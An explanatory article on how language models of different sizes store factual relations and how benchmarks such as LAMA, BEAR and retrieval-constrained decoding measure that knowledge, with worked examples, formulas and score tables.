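# How language models of different sizes store factual relations, and how those facts are extracted

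## What it means for a language model to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) until its predictions fit that writing. Much of the writing states facts, and a network that predicts it well stores some of those facts in its weights. A reasonably capable model given the words "The capital of Uganda is" will very likely continue with "Kampala", even though nobody programmed a list of capitals into it and it has no document to consult.

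Since about 2019, researchers have asked how the weights hold such a fact, how many facts fit in a model of a given size, and why a model sometimes fails to produce a fact it holds. The answers depend heavily on what "the model holds the fact" means, because the phrase covers at least three different claims. Following the Uganda prompt through a network makes these claims easier to tell apart.

### From a prompt to a next token

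Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Short common words usually get one token each, while names often break into several. Vocabularies differ a lot in size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 262,000 entries for its models, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives 32,064 for Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. Whether "Kampala" is a single token depends on the vocabulary, and this matters because some tests of factual knowledge only allow answers one token long.

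The model swaps each token for a vector, a row of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update of position *i* in layer *l* as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

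$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from the attention layer, which moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. Later positions are excluded, so in "The capital of Uganda is", the state at "capital" contains nothing about Uganda, while the state at "Uganda" can already reflect the words "The capital of". The model makes its prediction from the state at "is", which starts as the vector for that word alone, so any information about Uganda has to arrive through attention.

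The MLP layer makes the second addition, and it works on each position alone. It compares the state with a large set of key vectors $k_u$ and adds up the matching value vectors $v_u$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Here $g$ is a simple nonlinear function that sets how strongly each match counts. Geva and colleagues proposed this reading of the MLP layer as a memory of keys and values in 2021. On this reading, some key responds to "Uganda", and its value pushes the state towards "Kampala". It would be a mistake to take this too literally, because Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models without MLP layers stored about as much per parameter as ordinary ones, given enough training.

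After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at "is" by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

A language model divides probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary, so after "The capital of Uganda is", "Kampala" competes not only with "Nairobi" but also with "a" and "located", which can continue the sentence too. Suppose "a" gets 30%, "Kampala" 20% and no other city more than 1%. A tester who looks only at the top token will conclude that the model lacks the fact, while one who compares only city names will conclude that the model has it. The first test uses an open readout, which allows any output, and the second uses a restricted answer set, which limits the comparison to a fixed list.

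### Facts as triples

To test facts in bulk, researchers write them as fact triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Uganda, capital, Kampala). The format comes from knowledge bases like Wikidata, which store millions of triples. A relational prompt is a sentence template that states the relation, names the subject and leaves the object blank, as in "The capital of Uganda is". Replacing "Uganda" with "Kenya" gives a prompt for another fact.

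Relations differ in how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects can share an object. "Capital" is one-to-one, with exceptions such as South Africa, which has three capitals. "Continent" is many-to-one, since more than fifty other countries share the object of (Uganda, continent, Africa). "Has diplomatic relations with" is many-to-many, since Uganda has such relations with Kenya and many other states, and each of those states also has them with many others.

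How much a right or wrong answer shows about a model's knowledge depends on the kind of relation. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) included a baseline that always gives a relation's most frequent object, whatever the subject. It was right on about 24% of the paper's many-to-one facts and under 2% of its one-to-one facts. Naming Africa as Uganda's continent is therefore weak evidence that a model holds anything about Uganda in particular, while naming Kampala as its capital is much better evidence. With many-to-many relations, a true answer can be marked wrong. Asked to complete a sentence about whom Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with, BERT ranked India first and Uganda second. The answer key had Uganda, but India is also correct.

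### Where the question came from

Petroni and colleagues started this line of work by asking whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base. They tested released models unchanged, chiefly Google's BERT, which fills in a blanked-out word, on sentences like "Dante was born in ____". By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank with the right object. They called their scores a lower bound because a different wording might succeed where theirs failed. They also warned that BERT might get answers right merely because certain names tend to appear together in its training text.

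In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained Google's T5 models to answer quiz and search questions "closed-book", with no documents to read. Accuracy rose with every step up in model size on all three question sets. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it rose from 29.1% for the model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for the one with 11 billion.

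That is a fifty-fold increase in parameters for somewhat less than double the score. Further training of the 11-billion-parameter model on sentences with names and dates blanked out also helped, raising its score to 60.5% with no extra parameters. The scoring was also harsh. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers marked wrong on another of the question sets by hand, only 62% were actually wrong. The rest were rephrasings of the correct answer, correct answers missing from the key, or responses to questions nobody could answer without more context.

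*NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same basic trend for nanochat, a set of small open models. Giving the models a passage from their own training data that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 in the smallest size tested and by 1.9 in the largest, as one would expect if the larger models already held more of the answers.

### What counts as a larger model

Scale usually means the number of parameters (trained weights). It can also refer to width (the length of the residual-stream vector), depth (the number of layers) or the number of training tokens. In practice, these rarely change one at a time.

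Gemma 3 is a good example because Google DeepMind published the models' parameter counts and the amount of training data for each. The models range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the smallest, 302 million parameters are in the table of token vectors and 698 million are in the layers. The largest has 25.6 billion outside that table, so the layers grow about 37-fold, compared with 27-fold for the sizes in the models' names. Training data also grows, from 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model to 14 trillion for the largest. If the 27B model can name more capitals than the 1B model, it has had both more room to store them and seven times as much training data to learn them from.

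The effect of size is harder to isolate across model families, which also differ in architecture and training data. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* reports that Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, while Meta's Llama 8B, nearly the same size, is wider but has only 32 layers and was trained on 15 trillion. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that when a 70-billion-parameter Llama beats a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the cause could be the data, the architecture or the size. Even within one family, benchmark scores do not convert into amounts of knowledge. Llama 70B scores 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and Llama 7B scores 48.9%, but this does not mean that the larger model holds 1.3 times as many facts. To avoid these problems, Allen-Zhu and Li trained their own models on invented people, so that they controlled every fact.

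These comparisons are mostly impossible for the most widely used commercial models. The companies keep the weights private and seldom publish a parameter count, which is hard to infer from a model's output. In a 2025 leaderboard that Google DeepMind reproduced, the size column has numbers for the open models but a dash for GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's own Gemini. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the figure of over a trillion parameters for GPT-4 is a rumour. Published counts can also be ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token.

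### In the weights, in the internal states, in the answer

Someone who says that a model holds (Uganda, capital, Kampala) might mean that the fact is present in the weights, so that at least some input or test reveals it. They might also mean that an observer with access to the residual stream can decode the fact from the model's internal states while it processes the prompt, or that the model says "Kampala" when asked. People often conflate these meanings, but experiments have shown that the three don't always occur together.

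Researchers commonly decode a model's internal state in one of two ways. They can apply the unembedding matrix to a residual-stream vector from any layer, which gives a score for every token as if the network had ended there (*KnowledgeDebugger*, 2026). Or they can train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict some property from the state.

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it when asked a question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. With one fixed biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute over 99% of the time. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested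 them on the other half. The models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, mostly those about birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies. Models several times larger, which saw each biography up to 1,350 times, failed in the same way.

Probes showed that this happened because the models had tied the employer to all the details before it in the biography instead of to the person. Before the first attribute, when the model had little more than the name to go on, a probe could recover the employer only about 2% of the time, but it almost always succeeded just before the employer's name appeared. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, probes could recover nearly all the attributes before the first one appeared, and accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

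Suppose a model's training data mentioned Kampala in only one sentence, repeated endlessly: "Uganda became independent in 1962, uses the shilling and has its capital at Kampala." The model could always complete that sentence and still have no trace of Kampala in its state at "Uganda" when the prompt is "The capital of Uganda is". This is unlikely for a real capital, which appears on the web in thousands of different phrasings, but it is a more serious worry for facts that appear once or twice in stock phrasing.

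The next gap lies between decoding a fact and getting the model to say it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, added the true answer if it had not come up, and scored every candidate in several ways. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, one correct answer $a$ and one wrong answer $b$, that a scoring method $S$ puts in the right order:

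$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(b)}{\text{number of all pairs}}$$

One method for $S$ was the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another was a linear probe on the model's internal state after it read the question together with the candidate. The probe outperformed every method based on output probabilities for all three models and all four relations. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

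One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses", though it occasionally produced "Volvo", which also counted as correct and makes the example slightly less stark. Scoring by output probability ordered 3 of the 8 pairs correctly, while a probe on the model's internal states ordered all 8 correctly. The Uganda equivalent would be a model that keeps answering "Entebbe", the old colonial seat of government, while the probe rates "Kampala" higher.

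It is uncertain how much this shows. The probe was trained on other questions, so it cannot simply have memorised the answers. But it receives the candidate "Kampala" as part of its input and only has to classify whether it fits. This recognition task is easier than finding Kampala in the state at "Uganda" with no hint. Some of the gap also appears without a probe. Asking the models whether a given answer was true ranked the candidates better than their probability of producing it did.

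Whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on how it is asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers because the weights and training data of the leading ones are unavailable. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that begin with the passage leading up to it in the original article. It counts the fact as known only if the model correctly answers all four direct questions, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because one success in two tasks is enough for a fact to count as encoded, while one wrong answer in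 four is enough for it to count as not known. For example, if a model always completes "The capital of Uganda is" correctly but gives the wrong answer when asked which country has Kampala as its capital, the fact does not count as known.

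## Asking for a fact with a restricted set of answers

Nearly all tests that use a restricted answer set follow the same steps:

1. Choose a relation, such as "capital", and take facts with that relation from a knowledge base.
2. Write a template with a slot for the subject and a slot for the object: "The capital of [X] is [Y]."
3. Put a subject, say Uganda, in the first slot.
4. Try each allowed answer in the second slot and record the score the model gives it.
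5. Take the answer with the highest score and compare it with the key.

For a template $t$, a subject $s$, a set of allowed answers $A$ and a scoring method $S$, the model's answer is

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{a \in A} S(t(s, a))$$

The tests below differ mainly in what $A$ contains and what $S$ measures. They require only the probabilities a model assigns to text, although a tester can also enforce a list of answers like $A$ while the model writes its answer (retrieval-constrained decoding) or apply the list to a vector from inside the network.

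### LAMA and typed querying

Petroni and colleagues tested BERT on a test set they called LAMA, short for Language Model Analysis. Its largest factual part, T-REx, covers 41 Wikidata relations with at most 1,000 facts each. Each relation has one hand-written template with a blank for the object. This format suited BERT because it is a masked language model, which uses the text on both sides of a blank.

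LAMA only includes objects that are a single token. For longer objects, the researchers would have had to decide how many candidates to search and how to adjust for length, and they worried that these settings would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. The models also had vocabularies of very different sizes (about 800,000 entries for ELMo, an older model, and about 30,000 for BERT), and a larger vocabulary contains more wrong answers that could outrank the correct one. So every model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared. This restricts the answers only very loosely, since the candidates for a question about a city still include verbs and months.

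The scores for the two BERT models, in per cent, were:

| Kind of relation | Facts | Most frequent object every time | BERT-base (110M) | BERT-large (340M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

The larger model has three times the parameters of the smaller one and scored 1.2 points higher overall. The gap was wider on one-to-one facts, but these come from only two relations, "capital" and its inverse "capital of". On many-to-many facts, both models barely beat a baseline that ignores the subject.

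Many of the misses were close. BERT ranked the correct object in its top ten about 60% of the time. Some answers differed from the answer key only in form. BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" instead of "dog", and it put the Australian politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party instead of "Labor". Other answers were of the wrong type. When asked where a Philippine television show was created, BERT-large had "February" and "December" among its top five answers, because "created in" can introduce a date as well as a place.

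*Multilingual LAMA* (2021) introduced typed querying to deal with answers of the wrong type. In its example, English BERT completes the template "[X] was born in" with cities and multilingual BERT completes it with years, both of which are reasonable English. Typed querying restricts the answer set $A$ to objects that appear in the relation's own facts, so only cities are candidates for a birthplace.

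This still left out every answer longer than one token. *X-FACTR* (2020) extended LAMA-style prompts to longer answers and more languages, but its methods need extra settings, such as the number of tokens to generate. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) avoided generation.

### BEAR: ranking whole sentences

BEAR writes out one complete sentence for each allowed answer and compares their log-likelihoods. A sentence's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text, which is the sum over its tokens:

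$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with Uganda and four possible capitals. The sentence ending in "Kampala" scores −6.2, "Bandar Seri Begawan" −7.1, "Thimphu" −8.4 and "Buenos Aires" −9.8. Kampala has the highest score, so the model gets the fact right. Applying the softmax function to the four scores turns them into shares:

$$P(\text{Kampala} \mid \text{four options}) = \frac{e^{-6.2}}{e^{-6.2} + e^{-7.1} + e^{-8.4} + e^{-9.8}} \approx 0.65$$

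Bandar Seri Begawan gets 26%, Thimphu 7% and Buenos Aires 2%. Before this renormalisation, the Kampala sentence had a probability of only 0.2%, and all four sentences together had 0.3%. The 65% therefore compares Kampala only with the capitals of Brunei, Bhutan and Argentina, and it depends on which capitals are listed. If the tester added Nairobi and it scored −6.5, Kampala's share would fall to 44%. If Nairobi scored −6.0, it would rank above Kampala and the model would get the fact wrong.

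BEAR allows answers of any length, anywhere in the sentence. It also works with both causal models, which predict the next token, and masked models like BERT. Masked models don't define a probability for a whole sentence, so BEAR uses the pseudo-log-likelihood instead. It hides each token in turn, computes the model's probability for that token given the rest of the sentence, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. When the hidden token belongs to a word split into several tokens, BEAR also hides the later tokens of that word, because they would make the hidden one too easy to predict.

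Scoring the whole sentence is slow because a masked model has to process each sentence once per token. Scoring only the answer's tokens would be faster, but Wiland and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy considerably. A plausible reason is that the full score also reflects how well "Uganda" fits a sentence that contains "Kampala", which is additional evidence about the same fact.

To choose the facts, they started with the 234 relations in KAMEL, an earlier test set, and discarded two-thirds of them. They dropped relations that change over time, like a person's residence, and ones where Wikidata's lists are often incomplete, like the materials an object is made of. They also dropped all many-to-many relations, so that each question has exactly one correct answer.

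The large version of BEAR has 40,916 facts in 78 relations, and the standard version has 7,731 facts in 60. In the standard version, 46 relations are many-to-one, with 5 to 25 allowed answers each (about 23 on average). Within each of these relations, every answer is correct equally often. The other 14 relations are one-to-one, with up to 60 allowed answers. Each relation has three templates, and the BEAR score is the percentage of correct answers averaged over the templates.

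### Scores by size and family

Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models. Picking answers at random would score 4.7%.

| Family | Type | BEAR score (%) by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | causal | 125M: 16.4; 350M: 19.6; 1.3B: 31.5; 2.7B: 37.3; 6.7B: 43.8; 13B: 45.4; 30B: 47.9 |
| GPT-2 | causal | 137M: 13.5; 355M: 19.0; 812M: 22.2; 1.6B: 26.2 |
| Llama 2 | causal | 7B: 62.4; 13B: 66.9 |
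| Gemma | causal | 2B: 51.5; 7B: 63.7 |
| Mistral | causal | 7B: 65.4 |
| BERT | masked | 109M: 18.4; 335M: 19.9 |
| RoBERTa | masked | 125M: 16.4; 355M: 21.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | masked | 279M: 11.4; 561M: 14.3 |

Larger models did better in every family with more than one size. In OPT (2022), the family with the widest range of sizes, the score rose from 16.4% to 47.9% as the number of parameters increased 240-fold. Each doubling in size added about 6 points between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but only about 2 points between 13 and 30 billion. Every model chose from the same lists of answers, so these gains can't come only from larger models being better at naming a city where a city belongs.

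Size explains much less of the difference in scores between model families than within one. Gemma 2B scored higher than OPT 30B. The multilingual XLM-RoBERTa models scored below much smaller English ones, possibly because they had to spread their capacity over many languages while BEAR mostly covers English-language names. Masked models scored slightly higher than causal models of the same size.

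*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) reports newer scores on the same facts, using five templates per relation. The models that appear in both papers scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower with the five templates, so the two papers' scores are roughly comparable.

| Family | Type | Accuracy on BEAR (%) by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | causal | 1B: 37.6; 3B: 48.7; 8B: 62.2 |
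| Gemma 3 | causal | 270M: 15.5; 1B: 23.6; 4B: 40.5; 12B: 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | causal | 0.8B: 21.6; 2B: 30.7; 4B: 42.6; 9B: 51.0 |
| ModernBERT | masked | 149M: 16.8; 335M: 22.0 |

Accuracy rises with size here too, but newer models aren't clearly better than older ones. Llama 3.1 8B is level with Llama 2 7B, and Gemma 3 12B scores well below the original Gemma 7B. Gemma 3 may hold fewer facts, but its lower score could also come from instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The causal models in this second table are all instruction-tuned, while the original Gemma is a base model. Instruction tuning could change the probabilities a model gives to plain statements without removing any facts, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

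### What the restriction changes

Picking at random from LAMA's 21,000 tokens would be right about 0.005% of the time. On BEAR, it is right 1.7% of the time for one-to-one relations and 5.1% for many-to-one relations. Suppose a model holds a share $k$ of the facts and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)c$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

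With this correction, Llama 2 13B drops only from 66.9% to 65.3%, but the smallest GPT-2 drops from 13.5% to 9.2%. Llama's score is then about seven times GPT-2's instead of about five times, so uncorrected scores understate the gap between small and large models.

However, a model's knowledge of a fact can be partial. When Kissling and colleagues cut the lists for one-to-one relations to five answers, GPT-2 large (812 million parameters) got 49% right. Wiland and colleagues had measured 20% with the full lists. Correcting for guessing gives 36% and 19%, but the two figures would be equal if the model either knew a fact or guessed blindly. GPT-2 large seems to have partial information, enough to rank the right capital above four random ones but often not above all the others on the list. A score on a restricted test is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the list.

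Restricting the answers also removes those of the wrong type or form, and this alone can change how much a model appears to know. In *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, a software library for running BEAR, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025) tested the same BERT-base weights on the same T-REx facts with and without a restriction. The model got 31.3% right when any token in its vocabulary could fill the blank and 40.5% when only the relation's own objects could.

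The two measures diverged much further when the researchers continued training BERT on batches of scientific abstracts:

| Batches of abstracts | Open readout (% of original score) | Restricted answer set (% of original score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 24.1 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 38.6 |

The open test largely measured a change in BERT's writing style. By that test, BERT had forgotten three-quarters of the facts after one batch. After further batches, its top completions for "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented", which are typical words in an abstract.

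The restricted score also fell by about 60%, so some of the loss was probably real. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, since 38.6% of the original score is an accuracy of about 16%, and T-REx is so unbalanced that always giving the most frequent objects scores 22%. BERT's score on BEAR, where the answers are balanced, fell the least, which is better evidence that it kept some of its knowledge.

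Restricting the set of answers makes the model's general preference for certain answers affect the result more. A model without information about the subject will choose whichever allowed answer is most probable regardless of the subject. Ploner and colleagues estimated these preferences, called answer priors, for BEAR's continent relation, which has six answers that are each correct for the same number of subjects. They converted the scores for each subject into shares with the softmax function and averaged the shares over all subjects. A perfect model would give each continent an average share of one-sixth. RoBERTa-base favoured South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 and Mistral 7B favoured Europe.

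When the subjects were replaced with six generic ones, such as "it" and "the region", Mistral leaned towards Europe even more than GPT-2 did. But with real subjects, Mistral was right 98% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-2 and 45% for RoBERTa-base. So a strong prior doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers. Mistral had enough information about the places to override its prior, but GPT-2 often didn't.

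Shares like the 65% for Kampala usually overstate the probability that the model is right. Kissling and colleagues grouped answers by their share and compared the shares in each group with the percentage of answers that were correct. The average gap was 45 percentage points for BERT-base and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging over five templates, and counting a template as zero when it produced a different answer, made the gap much smaller. For OPT 6.7B, it fell from 15 points to 2.

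### Confounds and their remedies

**Majority answers.** In LAMA's continent relation, 72% of the correct answers are Antarctica, because random sampling from Wikidata picked up many Antarctic places, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, that few texts outside an encyclopedia mention. A model that always answers "Antarctica" would score 72% on this relation even if it stored no facts about these places.

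BEAR balances the answers and is weighted toward well-known subjects. Its standard version excludes entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. Models trained on Wikipedia still have some advantage. When Ploner and colleagues trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts or old books, the Wikipedia text raised their BEAR scores the most.

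**Revealing names.** A model can guess that Apple makes the Apple Watch from the name alone. LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names") is a version of LAMA that leaves out such questions. BERT-base scores 31.1% on LAMA but 21.8% on LAMA-UHN, where always guessing the most frequent object scores 23.8%. BEAR removes subjects whose names overlap with the answer, but string matching can't catch subtler clues, such as an Italian-sounding name that makes Rome a good guess for the birthplace.

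**Tokenisation.** If a test accepts only single-token answers, the facts it can cover depend on the model's tokeniser. One version of BERT keeps "Togo" whole and another splits it into two tokens, so Togo can be an answer for only one of them. RoBERTa splits 88% of the names of United Nations member states. Testing RoBERTa-base on LAMA this way would mean discarding 63% of the facts in an average relation and 90% of those in "capital". Comparing several models means discarding even more, because each answer must be a single token in all of them. Scoring whole sentences solves this problem because answers can have any number of tokens.

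A whole-sentence score can either add up the tokens' log-likelihoods or average them. Adding can put long names at a disadvantage, since every extra token lowers the total. Averaging can favor them too much, because the later tokens of a long name are often nearly certain once the first one is there. Suppose "Kampala" is one token and scores −5, while the three parts of "Bandar Seri Begawan" score −9, −0.3 and −0.1. The sums are −5 and −9.4, so Kampala ranks higher. The averages are −5 and about −3.1, so Bandar Seri Begawan ranks higher, but only because its later tokens are easy to predict from the first. Wiland and colleagues got better accuracy with sums, and Kissling and colleagues confirmed this.

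**Template wording.** BERT-base's accuracy on the capital relation fell by about 80% when the template used "has its governmental seat in" instead of "the capital of". A few countries have their government outside the capital, but far too few to explain the drop. The Llama 2 models showed no such drop. Part of the difference between BERT and Llama 2 on this relation therefore comes from how well they handle an unusual phrase, and restricting the set of answers doesn't remove that difference.

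BEAR deals with this by averaging over templates. The choice of template affects the total score less than it affects scores on single relations. In an example on the LM Pub Quiz project page that uses only the first template, GPT-2 gets 15.0%, compared with 13.5% over all three. The average measures how well a model does with ordinary wordings, not with the best possible wording, which the next group of methods tried to find.

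### Prompts tuned on other facts

Because the LAMA scores were only meant as a lower bound, other researchers used automatic methods to search for better prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared three of these methods on BERT-base. All three use training facts that cover the same relations as LAMA but do not appear in it.

LPAQA collects and paraphrases wordings and keeps those that do best on the training facts. AutoPrompt searches the vocabulary for tokens that make the correct answers more probable, even if they form no readable sentence. OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, drops the requirement that a prompt consist of words. A transformer turns words into vectors anyway, so OptiPrompt adjusts a few prompt vectors directly and leaves the model's weights alone. For each relation $r$, with training facts $D_r$, it minimises

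$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

On LAMA, the original hand-written prompts scored 31.1%, LPAQA 34.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%. These scores would suggest that BERT holds at least 50% more facts than Petroni and colleagues found, if the training facts can't help with the test facts. At first sight they can't, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born.

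Zhong and colleagues checked this by tuning prompts on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. Such a network has not been trained on any text and stores no facts, so every correct answer must come from the tuning. OptiPrompt still got some of the test facts right, mostly by finding vectors that made the network produce the relation's most frequent object, but some of its correct answers were other objects. AutoPrompt got nothing right with fully random weights, but it got some facts right when only BERT's token vectors were random.

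Two methods that don't use a language model show how simple statistics could produce these answers. Always giving the most frequent object in the training facts gets 17.3% of LAMA right. A Naive Bayes classifier that predicts the object only from the words in the subject's name gets 24.6%. It reaches 62.0% on manufacturers, where "BMW" in a car's name identifies the manufacturer, and 59.6% on the "member of" relation, where it apparently learned that anything with "football" in its name is a member of FIFA.

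To estimate how much of the improvement was due to this, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if the Naive Bayes classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random token vectors did after training on the same facts, and hard otherwise.

| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
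| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt scored 27 points higher than the hand-written prompts on the easy facts but only 2 points higher on the hard ones, so most of its apparent success probably came from the training facts. OptiPrompt's gain of 9 points on the hard facts is more convincing evidence that BERT held facts the hand-written prompts had missed, though it isn't conclusive, because a better method might predict some of the hard facts from the training data too.

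The capital relations are a useful check because knowing other countries' capitals is almost no help in guessing Uganda's. On these relations, the hand-written prompts scored highest at 68.0%, compared with 60.7% for the best version of OptiPrompt and 58.0% for AutoPrompt.

A tuned prompt's score is therefore not a lower bound on what the model stores, because the prompt itself adds information. Subtracting the random-model score doesn't fully correct for this. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but on pretrained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the majority answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the "position held" relation contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. The search could steer the pretrained model toward a common answer but not the random one, so the random-model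 control can underestimate how much of the score comes from the facts used to tune the prompt.

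## What larger models store and what they can say

When a small model gives the wrong capital for Uganda and a larger one gives the right one, the small model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. A BEAR score doesn't distinguish these cases because both count as wrong answers. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by making the fact easier to produce, with a list of valid answers or a passage that leads up to the fact, and by looking for the fact inside the network.

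### Writing only valid answers

El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, asked ordinary questions but stopped the model from writing anything except a valid answer. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", retrieval-constrained decoding works like this:

1. A retriever collects every object that a knowledge base lists for the relation. Here that means every capital, each with one fixed spelling from Wikipedia's page titles.
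2. A program arranges the names in a prefix tree, in which each path spells out one name token by token.
3. The model writes its answer, but at each step it can only choose a token that continues a path in the tree.
4. At the end of a name, the model either stops or writes a separator and starts another name, since some questions have several answers.

The model's weights stay the same, but the tree helps somewhat with spelling. If only one capital on the list begins with "Bandar", the tree supplies "Seri Begawan" once the model writes "Bandar".

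The researchers tested 11 open models on two sets of questions. YAGO-QA has 19,137 questions from YAGO, a cleaned-up version of Wikidata, and KAMEL supplied another 12,200 on more specialised relations. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answers that are correct and the share of the correct answers that the model gives. The results for the two families with several sizes were:

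| Model | YAGO-QA, open | YAGO-QA, constrained | Gain | KAMEL, open | KAMEL, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9 | 24.3 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 17.6 |
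| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 46.0 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 32.0 |

The other four models, from Microsoft and Mistral, gained between 6 and 12 points on YAGO-QA.

Restricting models to a list of valid answers raised larger models' scores by more points, but not by a larger percentage. Among models with at least 1 billion parameters, YAGO-QA scores rose by about 40% to 80% with no clear trend by size, so testing without the list undercounted the facts in small and large models to a similar degree. Even with the list, the two smallest models scored below a baseline that always gives the relation's most frequent object, which scored 5.1 on YAGO-QA. If these two models store many of the facts, the list isn't enough to extract them.

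The constraint made a more striking difference on KAMEL. Llama 8B and Llama 70B got the same score with an open readout, so a tester would have concluded that nearly nine times as many parameters added nothing. With the constraint, the larger model scored almost twice as high as the smaller one.

El Hamdani and colleagues emphasise that the constrained 8B model slightly outscored the unconstrained 70B model on YAGO-QA. This reflects the difference between the tests more than the difference between the models, since the 70B model scores 13 points higher when both are constrained.

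Some of the gain comes from the scoring, which required an exact match. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model with an open readout answered "marble" in a full sentence. This counted as wrong because the answer key has "Tuckahoe marble", which the constrained model produced. In other cases the answer itself changed. When asked for the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the open model answered Punjabi and the constrained model correctly answered Hindi.

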